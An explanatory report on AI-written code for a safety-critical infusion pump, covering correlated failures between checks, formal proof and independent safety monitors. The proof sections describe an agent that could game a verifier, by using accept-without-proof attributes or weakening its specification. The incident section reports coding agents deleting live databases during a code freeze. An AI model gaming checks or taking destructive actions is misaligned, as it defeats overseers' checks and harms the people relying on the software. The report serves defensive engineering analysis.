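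Testing the reviewers separately would not reveal the difference. Suppose the manufacturer showed them all 50 faulty changes, including those that the tests catch:

| | Caught among the 40 that tests also catch | Caught among the 10 that tests miss | Total caught | Escape both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | 20 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Dependent reviewers | 24 | 1 | 25 | 9 |

Both groups catch exactly half of the faults. The manufacturer knows only that tests miss ten faults and reviewers miss 25, so anywhere from zero to ten could get past both. If nine did, it would need an agent that gets 99.95% of its changes right to stay within one faulty release a year. If the checks were independent, it would need 99.92%.

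Two checks have dependent failures if they miss the same cases more often than they would by chance. This can happen even without an obvious shared cause, such as a common author. A boundary case that is hard to think of when writing a test is also hard to think of when reading the code.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers faced this problem with N-version programming long before AI wrote code. In this method, separate teams write their own versions of the same program, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority result. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

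Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption in 1984 and published the full results in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

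Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 got more than 99.9% of the inputs right. But two or more programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed. A statistical test rejected independence with 99% confidence.

Combining versions still helped. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a group of three on about 40. If the failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed on no more than 1.5 inputs in a million.

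Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the students in the experiment had used a casual development process and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) describes such a process. Its rules isolate the teams from each other, limit how they communicate and require them to work in different ways.

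Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The UCLA team said its later experiment showed different results, but that experiment counted identical faults and did not test whether failures coincided. A NASA study of 20 programs, written with methods close to UCLA's, did test this and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

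The reply makes the stronger argument on independence. Better development might still reduce shared failures, but that would need experimental evidence. Knight and Leveson also found that faults in unrelated parts of two programs could make both fail on the same inputs. Two checks can therefore fail together for different reasons.

Assuming that software versions fail independently greatly affects a reliability claim. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers three versions that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, the chance that the majority fails within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be as high as about 1 in 100. Proving by experiment that joint failures are rare enough would take as long as testing the whole system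 for the same failure rate.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the launch-interceptor experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models, from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the same kind of entry test as the students' programs. On a million inputs, two or more of these 48 programs failed together 429 times. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 115. They traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

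Voting again helped on average. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs in a million and a group of three on 131, and about two thirds of all possible groups never failed. But the average improvement was only threefold, compared with about seventeenfold for the students' programs. If the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure per million inputs.

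*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in short programs that 12 models wrote for 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of completely correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that possible gain. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or prompt wording.

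Models also share mistakes outside programming. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. Using the two best models as author and reviewer may therefore make the review less independent than one would expect from two different models.

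Such questions somewhat exaggerate the problem for code review, because every model can choose the same tempting wrong option. Agreement between models is still poor evidence that they are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, though on too few questions to establish how often this happens.

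One experiment gives some support for using a second model in review. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents, ten of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. According to the log, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

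GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a different model or because it was a better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better as a reviewer than the original model. Song also discarded one set of same-model reviews of doubtful origin and had no raw output for the others, so the result needs to be replicated independently.

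### What independence requires

The review, like the expected test results, should be based on the hospital's original request, not the agent's interpretation of it. A reviewer that relies on the agent's summary may accept a mistaken assumption, such as that weights are whole kilograms. A reviewer that hasn't seen the request can't tell that a limit should include a child of exactly 10 kg.

A fresh session of the same model removes the influence of the earlier conversation but not the model's blind spots, so a different model of similar ability is a better choice for the AI review. The agent must not be able to change the reviewer's instructions or the choice of reviewer, just as it must not edit the safety tests.

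Keeping the agent, the tester and the reviewer separate doesn't help if the request is unclear. If it doesn't specify how precisely nurses enter a patient's weight, all three may independently assume whole kilograms. Someone who knows the neonatal ward therefore has to check the request before the agent writes any code.

The manufacturer can then measure how much the review adds by collecting real faults that passed the tests, putting them back into ordinary-looking changes in a test copy of the software, and counting how many the reviewers find. Twenty such faults are enough to tell a reviewer who catches half from one who catches a tenth. The first has about a 2% chance of finding five or fewer, and the second has about a 1% chance of finding six or more.

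## Can proof or a simple safety monitor replace a high pass rate?

Tests and reviewers often miss the same faults. A manufacturer can depend on them less by proving mathematically that the code meets its specification. It can also accept that the AI-written code will sometimes fail, and add a small, simple program that stops the pump when this happens.

### A proof of the dose limit

Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification on every permitted input, with a computer checking each step of the proof. The specification has to be in a formal language that leaves nothing open to interpretation. In Dafny, a programming language designed for this purpose, programmers write the specification next to the code. Here is the dose-limit function from earlier, with the agent's fault still in it:

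```dafny
method DoseLimit(weight: real) returns (limit: int)
  requires weight > 0.0
  ensures weight <= 10.0 ==> limit == 5
  ensures weight > 10.0 ==> limit == 20
{
  if weight < 10.0 { limit := 5; }
  else { limit := 20; }
}
```

The `requires` line sets a condition that any code calling the function must meet. The `ensures` lines describe what the function must then return. Dafny's verifier searches for a weight that meets the first condition and breaks one of the others. At exactly 10 kg, the code returns 20 but the specification allows only 5, so the verifier rejects the program. If the agent changes "<" to "<=", the verifier proves that the function meets its specification for every positive weight.

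Trying all 1,496 possible weights would have found this fault too. But the pump's control software also reacts to the order in which nurses press buttons and alarms go off, and there are far too many possible sequences to test. A proof can cover all of them, but for code with loops, the verifier usually needs annotations, such as a statement that remains true each time the loop repeats. Few engineers have learned to write these, which is one reason formal verification is rare in industry.

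### What the proof leaves out

The proof shows only that the code meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. If an engineer types 100 kg instead of 10 kg in the `ensures` lines, the verifier will accept code that gives most adults the infant limit.

It also depends on the rest of the program. If another function passes a 4 kg infant's weight in grams, `DoseLimit` receives 4,000 and correctly returns the adult limit. Requiring a weight of at most 150 would expose this mistake if the manufacturer also verifies the calling function.

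Proofs of this kind usually don't cover speed or memory, so an air alarm with proven logic could still respond too slowly to be useful. *AxDafny* (2026), which describes an AI system that writes verified Dafny programs, reports proofs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems. When the researchers translated these 52 programs into Python and ran them, 44 exceeded the time limit, two ran out of memory and six passed. Some of these failures may be due to the translation, because Python is a slow language.

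The proof also does not cover a broken air sensor or a fault in the compiler that turns the verified code into processor instructions, so the manufacturer still has to test the finished pump. Dafny has attributes that make it accept a claim without proof. An agent that retries until the verifier passes its code could use one of them, so the manufacturer has to ban them, just as it bans edits to the safety tests.

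### How often AI systems produce a valid proof

Success depends mainly on how much of the work the AI has to do. The easiest task is to add annotations to a program whose code and specification people have already written. DafnyBench has 782 such programs, averaging about 53 lines. Claude 3 Opus completed 68% of them when the benchmark came out, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). In January 2026, *DafnyPro* reported 86%, and in June *AxDafny* reported 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

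Writing both the code and the proof from a formal specification is harder, and the results vary with the language. The Vericoding benchmark has more than 12,000 problems of this kind. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the share solved by at least one tested model was 82.2% in Dafny, 44.3% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 26.8% in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. GPT-5 was the best single model in Verus and Lean, solving 30.9% and 17.9%. Newer models would probably do better.

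The hardest task starts from a request in ordinary language, as the pump's agent does. *VeriContest* (2026) tested ten models on 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust and published these results for the best one in May:

| What the model had to write | Success |
|---|---|
| Code from a description | 97.51% |
| Formal specification from a description | 57.16% |
| Proof for given code and specification | 13.82% |
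| All three | 6.76% |

These figures may already be out of date, since a paper from October has the title *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026).

For safety, failing to produce a proof matters less than writing faulty code. If the pump's agent proved only one change in ten correct, the manufacturer could reject the other nine and lose only time and the money spent on computing. Proof can therefore replace a high pass rate, but only if code with a valid proof is almost never wrong.

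### Proofs of the wrong thing

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method of generating verified programs. On a set of simple Python tasks, the Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line. For these programs, the verifier had checked basic matters, such as whether the program would finish, but not whether its result was right. The method's prompt contained no `ensures` lines, so the model was following its example.

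Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a separately written specification. Another 3.4% had conditions written directly into the code, which can also be meaningful, so the 1.9% understates how many of the proofs were useful.

Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any program whose proof is not tied to a specification. Of 1,080 Rust programs in which it had verified every part, 124 (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On a harder set, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Some of these failures could come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests, but one likely cause is a specification that is too weak. In their example, a program should find the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires that the result not be negative. The verifier therefore accepts a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

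If the pump's agent wrote both the specification and the code and did equally well, one in every seven to nine verified changes would be wrong. The manufacturer can accept only one wrong dosing change in 1,200.

### Who checks an AI-written specification?

A person who knows the hospital's needs has to approve the specification. This is easier than reviewing the code if the specification is short. For example, a nurse with no programming experience could confirm that a child of exactly 10 kg should get the lower limit, if an engineer asked in plain language.

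The manufacturer can also test a specification by running it on examples. A good specification accepts a limit of 5 for a 10 kg child and rejects a limit of 20. Vempaty and colleagues applied this kind of check to 1,316 programs that had valid proofs and had passed their tests, and 535 (41%) passed the check. For most of the rest, the code was probably right, but the proof did not guarantee it. As with expected test results, the examples must come from the hospital's request, not from the agent.

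*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) supports a similar division of work for programs that monitor other software. Language models may translate requirements into formal specifications, but people have to validate those specifications, and conventional formal tools should build the monitor from them.

Once someone has approved the specification, the agent must not be able to edit it. Otherwise it could get a proof accepted by weakening the specification instead of correcting the code.

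### FORGE: verifying Java through a model

Companies that build safety-relevant software seldom use Dafny or Lean. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore built FORGE, a system that lets an agent write ordinary Java and then extracts formal models from it. It works in seven phases:

| Phase | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Draw up a list of numbered requirements |
| 2 | An agent writes the Java code; tools check that it compiles, covers every requirement and follows the coding rules |
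| 3 | A parser turns the code into a structured data model |
| 4 | A script extracts a state machine, which describes the controller's modes and what makes it switch between them |
| 5 | Templates produce three formal descriptions |
| 6 | Three verifiers check the descriptions, and an audit rejects proofs that had nothing to prove |
| 7 | A program turns each failure into a correction tied to lines of Java, and the agent tries again |

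The three verifiers check different properties. Dafny checks the conditions for each switch between modes. FDR4 checks whether the controller can get stuck or enter an endless internal loop. Isabelle, a program for checking mathematical proofs, checks that every mode has a way forward and that certain rules about the controller's data always hold.

Wei and colleagues tested FORGE with Claude Opus 4.8 on three robot controllers: a ground robot (221 lines of Java), the safety controller of an underwater vehicle (613 lines) and a robot that searches for chemical leaks (618 lines). They ran each case five times, and all 15 runs passed every check after two or three rounds. The verification tools took about two to 15 minutes per run, excluding the agent's writing time. Without any feedback, none of 30 single attempts passed. When the agent received compiler errors and the results of other early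 checks, but not the verifiers' results, the final code failed at least one verifier in all 15 runs.

The feedback clearly helps the agent satisfy the verifiers, but the 30 failures don't show that the first drafts were dangerous. All ten drafts for the chemical detector failed to compile, and all ten for the ground robot used a name that clashed with a reserved word. In another case, Isabelle rejected an empty final mode that was harmless in the Java program.

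A more serious weakness is that Dafny checks the generated code against conditions that come from that same code. If the agent made the ground robot turn 5 cm from an obstacle instead of 50 cm, the same wrong distance would probably appear in the condition, and the proof would succeed. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements coverage check finds missing functions but not incorrect ones.

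Nobody has yet proved that the extracted model always behaves like the Java program. FORGE bans several common Java features to make extraction possible, and the agent had little trouble avoiding them. Wei and colleagues compare these restrictions to the MISRA rules for C.

Wei and colleagues call their results a step toward certification because the verifiers produce kinds of evidence that the safety standards recognise, and an engineer can trace each result to a requirement. They say this is "not a certification", which would also need validated requirements, independent checking, records of the development process and qualified tools.

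### Letting a monitor override the AI-written code

The manufacturer can also add a monitor, a separate program that checks the dosing software and overrides it when necessary. For example, the pump could have a second processor with its own flow sensor. The monitor would run on this processor, compare the measured flow with the maximum allowed for the patient's weight, and cut power to the motor if the flow is too high. It needs only a few dozen lines of code, which people can write, prove correct and test thoroughly. The agent has no access to the monitor.

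The monitor can also stay the same for years while the agent changes the dosing software with every merge, so the monitor's proof and test results remain valid.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how much reliability such a monitor adds. Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B reactor, where a much simpler hard-wired system backs up a main protection system of about 100,000 lines of code. Someone might plausibly claim that the backup had no faults, which nobody could claim about the main system.

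Treat each infusion as one demand, and suppose the dosing software delivers too much on one infusion in 1,000. A patient gets an overdose only if the monitor fails on the same infusion. A monitor without faults never fails, so the patient gets an overdose only if the dosing software fails and the monitor has a fault:

chance of an overdose ≤ chance that the dosing software fails × chance that the monitor is imperfect

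If the monitor has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault, the result is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby show that the same multiplication works with a failure rate per hour for software that runs continuously.

Engineers can't multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs like this, because difficult inputs can make both fail together, as happened with several programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Here the second number is the probability that the monitor has a fault at all. The monitor either has a fault or doesn't, whichever patient is on the pump, so a failure of the dosing software on one infusion doesn't make a fault in the monitor more likely. To be safe, Littlewood and Rushby also assume that a faulty monitor fails every time the main software does, so the true chance of an overdose could be much lower than the formula gives.

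### What a monitor does to the required pass rate

The manufacturer tolerates one serious injury in 100 years from dosing faults and estimates that each released fault has a 50% chance of causing one. These figures led to the requirement that 99.92% of dosing changes be correct. Suppose that the monitor would catch every dangerous dosing fault if it works. A released fault can then injure someone only if the monitor is imperfect:

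injuries per faulty release = 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005

tolerable faulty releases a year = 0.01 ÷ 0.005 = 2

The manufacturer's tests and reviewers still miss one faulty change in ten, so the agent could get up to 20 of its 240 dosing changes a year wrong and still be good enough. It would have to get about 92% right, which the current agent, at 95%, would do.

However, few monitors catch every kind of fault. If the agent leaves the factor of 60 out of the dose formula, the patient gets far too little of the drug, and a monitor that checks only for high flow will not detect the error. If the agent's code rounds weights to whole kilograms, a 600-gram infant with a prescribed dose of 2 µg/kg/min gets 3.3, still below the limit of 5. If one in ten dangerous dosing faults escapes the monitor, the required share of correct changes rises from 92% to 99.2%. Extending the monitor to these faults would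 then help far more than making it more reliable on the faults it already covers.

According to Littlewood and Rushby, aircraft guidelines already suggest a similar arrangement, in which a level A system can consist of a main channel developed to level C and a monitor developed to level A. An agent could then write the main channel. This would relax the requirements only to a limited extent, because DO-178C has almost as many objectives for level C as for level A, although far fewer of them require independent checking.

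### How sure are the two numbers?

Multiplying the two numbers is valid if both are right, but the manufacturer has to estimate them. For the dosing software, a test rig could run the roughly 3,000 failure-free infusions needed to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for every release. The chance that the monitor is imperfect is harder to estimate. Littlewood and Rushby think values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible for simple software with strong evidence, including formal proof, but they admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. A proof alone does not make the monitor perfect, because its specification could be wrong. A single failure in the monitor's final tests would also show that it is imperfect, and the manufacturer would then have to replace it.

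The same gap in the request or the same wrong weight from the nurse can also make both programs fail. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a separate term for shared causes and suggest 1 in 100,000, the lowest value that British nuclear regulators recommend claiming. That brings the example's total to about 2 in 100,000. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* repeats the calculation with a monitor that is ten times less likely to be imperfect, and the total falls only to 1.1 in 100,000. Beyond that point, the manufacturer gains more from checking the shared requirements and giving the monitor its own sensors.

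An assessor can also state how confident they are in each number. If they are 95% sure that the main software fails less than once in 10,000 demands and 90% sure that the chance of an imperfect monitor is below 1 in 10,000, they can be at least 85% sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. Littlewood and Rushby summarise this rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The doubts here add up to 15%, which is a lot for such a strong claim.

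Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later adapted the argument to a "quasi-perfect" second channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. Burns and Littlewood also extended it, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, to programs that must respond within a deadline, a requirement that proofs in Dafny usually don't cover. In their design, the main channel performs all the functions, and engineers measure how long it takes. The second channel performs only the critical ones, and engineers calculate its longest possible running time from the code and a model of the processor. If the deadline is too late, the system can be unsafe even when both channels meet it.

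### The cost of false alarms

A monitor can also stop a pump that is working correctly. If the drug is keeping up the patient's blood pressure, a sudden stop can be as dangerous as an overdose. A false stop also takes only one failure, while an overdose takes two. If the monitor stopped a healthy pump once in 10,000 hours, the fleet of 10,000 pumps would have 4,000 false stops a year.

Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 incident in which an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled. A monitor was designed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as faulty data. As the pilots struggled to recover, the aircraft really did roll that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset and their instrument screens went blank for a while. The monitor had worked exactly as specified, so proving that its code met the specification would not have prevented this.

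Attempts to avoid false alarms can weaken a monitor. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit measured the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to prevent false alarms. They argue that a monitor should check conditions from the safety analysis of the whole system, such as how fuel should be distributed between the tanks, because the mistake is often in the requirements for individual programs.

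If a false alarm would have serious consequences, Littlewood and Rushby would want the chance that the monitor has a fault that causes false alarms to be as low as 1 in a million, or about 1 in 1,000 if extensive testing has also shown that false alarms are rare. This requirement is easier to meet if the monitor's response is milder. For example, the pump's monitor could sound an alarm and reduce the flow to the permitted maximum instead of stopping the motor.

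### Which properties suit proof or a monitor

Proof suits properties that someone can define exactly. A monitor also needs a reliable way to detect the danger and a safe action to take. For the pump, this gives different answers for different properties:

| Property | Proof | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The motor stops when there is air in the line | Suitable for the program's logic, not for the sensor | Suitable, with its own air sensor |
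| The flow never exceeds the limit for the patient's weight | Suitable for the calculation | Suitable, with its own flow sensor |
| The patient gets the prescribed dose | Suitable if people have checked the formula | Suitable only if the monitor repeats the calculation |
| The infusion never stops without good reason | Suitable for the logic, but hardware can also fail | Unsuitable if all it can do is stop the motor |
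| Nurses read the screen correctly | Unsuitable, because no formula defines it | Unsuitable |

A lower pass rate is therefore easiest to justify for changes whose only dangerous effects are too much flow or air in the line. A change to the screen layout still needs a high pass rate, even though it looks harmless, because a nurse who misreads the dose can enter a wrong one that is still within the limit.

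## What has happened where AI-written changes were released?

The checks a manufacturer applies before release all depend on estimates of how many faults will go undetected. Companies that have released AI-written changes can compare those estimates with their own records of incidents and reverted changes. Much of the public evidence comes from online services and from companies with a commercial or reputational interest in the results.

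### Amazon's outages in March 2026

For about six hours on 5 March 2026, shoppers on Amazon's website could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the outage tracker Downdetector (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*), and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". The site had four high-severity incidents within a week.

Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages at a meeting on 10 March. In a briefing note for the meeting, seen by the Financial Times, Amazon staff described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each did widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. They also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards "are not yet fully established", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*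 (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes this as a new requirement on top of the company's normal code review.

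Amazon disputes much of this account. In a public statement, it denies introducing a new approval rule for engineers who use AI tools. It says that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its own systems for letting one team's mistake spread further than it should have, and says that the Financial Times has corrected some of its claims.

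The two accounts of AI's role may both be accurate. A change that a person writes on an AI's advice is AI-assisted but not AI-written. The accounts also cover different periods: the trend in the briefing note went back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's statement covers outages from about a week. Amazon could be right about that week even if AI had contributed to several earlier incidents.

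According to NDTV, which cites a Business Insider report on internal documents, Amazon then announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers working on these systems must document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* explains that Amazon wanted to add "controlled friction" while it worked on longer-term safeguards. The reset appears to cover all changes to these systems, whether or not AI helped write them, which is consistent with Amazon's denial that it has a special rule for AI. A general rule is also easier to enforce, because nobody has to decide how much AI help makes a change "AI-assisted".

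Amazon had responded similarly to an earlier incident at its cloud business, AWS, involving its AI coding tool Kiro. It attributed that incident to misconfigured access controls and began requiring peer review for access to live systems. A spokesperson said the company had no "compelling evidence" that incidents are more common with AI tools. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that Amazon provided no data for others to check this.

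### Why incident reports alone give no failure rate

Even if Amazon is right that AI played a part in one of the four incidents, that count doesn't show whether AI-assisted changes were riskier than others, because Amazon has not published what share of that week's changes were made with AI. If the share was 80%, AI-assisted changes would have caused incidents a twelfth as often as the others, and if it was 5%, about six times as often. Even with the share known, four incidents would be too few for a reliable comparison.

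What a manufacturer needs is a change failure rate, the share of released changes that cause an incident, a rollback or an urgent fix.

A rise in incidents doesn't necessarily mean that each change is more likely to fail. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, cites a tracker that lists 63 significant outages at four large cloud companies since 2020, most of which began with a change. Of these, 19 happened in 2026, compared with an average of about seven a year before. If the companies also released two and a half times as many changes in 2026 as in an average earlier year, the failure rate per change hardly moved, even though customers had more outages.

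Woodruff also describes two incidents in which coding agents destroyed data. In July 2025, an agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on code changes. In April 2026, another agent deleted a start-up's live database and all its volume backups in nine seconds, with a single command to the hosting service. A manufacturer can learn from these incidents which permissions to withhold from an agent, but not how often agents destroy data.

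### Comparing AI-written and human-written changes

Large comparisons of changes by people and AI point in different directions. At Intercom, engineers reverted AI-written backend changes a tenth as often as human-written ones. At Meta, changes that went through automated review, most of them presumably simple, caused incidents a fiftieth as often as others. Woodruff cites three studies with less favourable results:

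| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery (2025) | Survey of people who work in software | More AI use goes with faster delivery but less stable releases |
| Faros AI | About 22,000 developers | Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% in teams that used AI heavily |
| CodeRabbit | 470 open-source pull requests | 10.83 issues per AI-generated pull request, 6.45 per human-written one |

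Faros AI's figure is the closest to a change failure rate because it divides incidents by pull requests. The 242.7% increase means about 3.4 times as many incidents per pull request. But the figure compares teams or periods, not AI-written and human-written changes. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also be growing quickly or building newer products, which could cause more incidents anyway. The median review in the same teams took about five times as long, so overloaded reviewers could explain part of the increase.

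Part of the rise may come from larger pull requests. If their size grew 1.7-fold, as the median did at the company that He and colleagues studied, incidents per pull request would also rise 1.7-fold even if incidents per line stayed the same. That would leave a twofold rise unexplained.

CodeRabbit's result is weaker evidence of failures in use, because an "issue" in a pull request can be anything from a security hole to a confusing name, and engineers may fix it before release. CodeRabbit also counted issues per pull request, so larger AI-generated changes would have more issues even if the code were equally good. CodeRabbit sells AI code review and Faros AI sells software for measuring engineering teams, so both companies benefit if customers worry about AI-written code.

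The favourable results from Intercom and Meta have the opposite weakness, because agents often get the easier tasks. An agent could do better than people on its own tasks while the company has more incidents overall, because reviewers have less time for everything else. A company that measures only the revert rate of AI-written changes would miss that effect.

A fair comparison would randomly assign similar tasks to people and agents, put all the changes through the same checks, and follow them for the same length of time. Ordinary services release enough changes to do this. A company needs about 2,300 changes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 2%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 of each. The infusion pump's dosing code has only 240 changes a year,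 so a field comparison could show that an agent was much worse than people, but not that it met the limit of one wrong change in 1,200.

### Surveys by vendors

Two companies that sell fault-finding tools have surveyed engineering managers about AI-written code. One of them, Undo, which makes debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. Of these, 81% reported an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months, according to *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

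That percentage is compatible with very different failure rates. If a company released 1,000 AI-assisted changes a month and one in 3,600 caused an incident, it would have an 81% chance of at least one incident in six months. A company that released 100 changes a month would have the same chance if one in 360 caused an incident. The survey result therefore depends on how much code companies release as well as how good it is. Leaders of large companies would probably also report at least one incident linked to human-written code over six months.

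The leaders in Undo's survey also estimated that engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before the team fully understands it. These are managers' impressions, and the 35% figure would be hard to measure even with access to the code. But 79% said that their release cycles were no faster than before AI, which is more credible because it doesn't make people who have invested in the technology look good.

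The second survey comes from New Relic, which sells software for monitoring programs in use. Leaders rated AI-generated code as better than their own engineers' code at review, but reported that it caused nearly twice as many critical problems once it was running. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* attributes this to faults that appear only under real loads, in unusual cases or when several processes run at once. Most teams also said they often release AI-generated code without checking it line by line.

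The explanation is plausible, since code can read well and still fail on rare inputs. But the twofold difference is a matter of opinion unless the companies recorded whether AI or a person wrote the code behind each incident, and how much code from each they released. At a company where AI writes most of the code, most incidents will involve AI-written code even if it is as reliable as human code. New Relic sells monitoring tools, and nearly all the leaders surveyed supported more monitoring of AI-generated code.

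IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* quotes a finding by Veracode, which sells security testing, that 45% of AI-generated code contains vulnerabilities. A manufacturer would also need the equivalent figure for human-written code on the same tasks to tell whether switching to AI would make its software less secure.

### Two November outages that nobody attributes to AI

Conventional changes can also pass good checks and do a lot of harm. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed worldwide for 23 hours and 50 minutes, along with services that depend on it. Some British hospitals cancelled operations, and the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Office software can therefore become safety-relevant without anyone designing it for that role.

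The outage began with a fix that Microsoft's engineers made in July to the gateway servers, which pass users' traffic to services such as email. The fix contained a new fault that, under certain loads, made many processes wait for the same locked resource until the server stopped responding. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* quotes Microsoft's preliminary report: "For more than three months, the change was deployed worldwide without impact." Microsoft's load tests had missed the fault because they used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the fault was worse on machines with more cores.

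About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft switched Teams, its chat and meeting service, to the gateway that also serves Exchange Online. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service, so the remaining servers each had to carry about 16% more traffic. When American traffic reached its daily peak, servers began to freeze. Microsoft's systems redirected users to working servers, which then froze too, and in less than two hours more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure, but a separate problem prevented them from working.

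Microsoft described the outage as "not related to cyber or AI". El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that the company's later post-incident report also ruled out the use of AI tools. Like the fault in the pump code that rounds patients' weights, this one appeared after a long failure-free record, when the operational profile changed.

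The next day, the FAA stopped all departures in the United States for almost five hours. The data that controllers use to talk to pilots and track aircraft had become unreliable at 17 of the FAA's 22 main control centres. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that about 3,500 aircraft were in the air. Controllers landed them safely with the radios and radar that still worked.

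This failure began with a new router at a communications site in Arkansas. A technician from the contractor L3Harris tried to install it on 21 October and failed. He tried again on 13 November, not knowing that the fibre-optic line he was connecting was faulty. In testimony reported by Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the technician forced the change through, which set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line. L3Harris instead emphasises an incompatibility between two types of router and has asked the manufacturer for a software modification, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. Both problems could have contributed, and the FAA's analysis is still preliminary.

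Roda points out in *When nobody checks the work* that the FAA's backup communications ran on the same network, so the flood could affect the main and backup systems together. Officials did not link the failure to the agency's new AI system for planning air traffic, although that system had expanded nationwide three days earlier.

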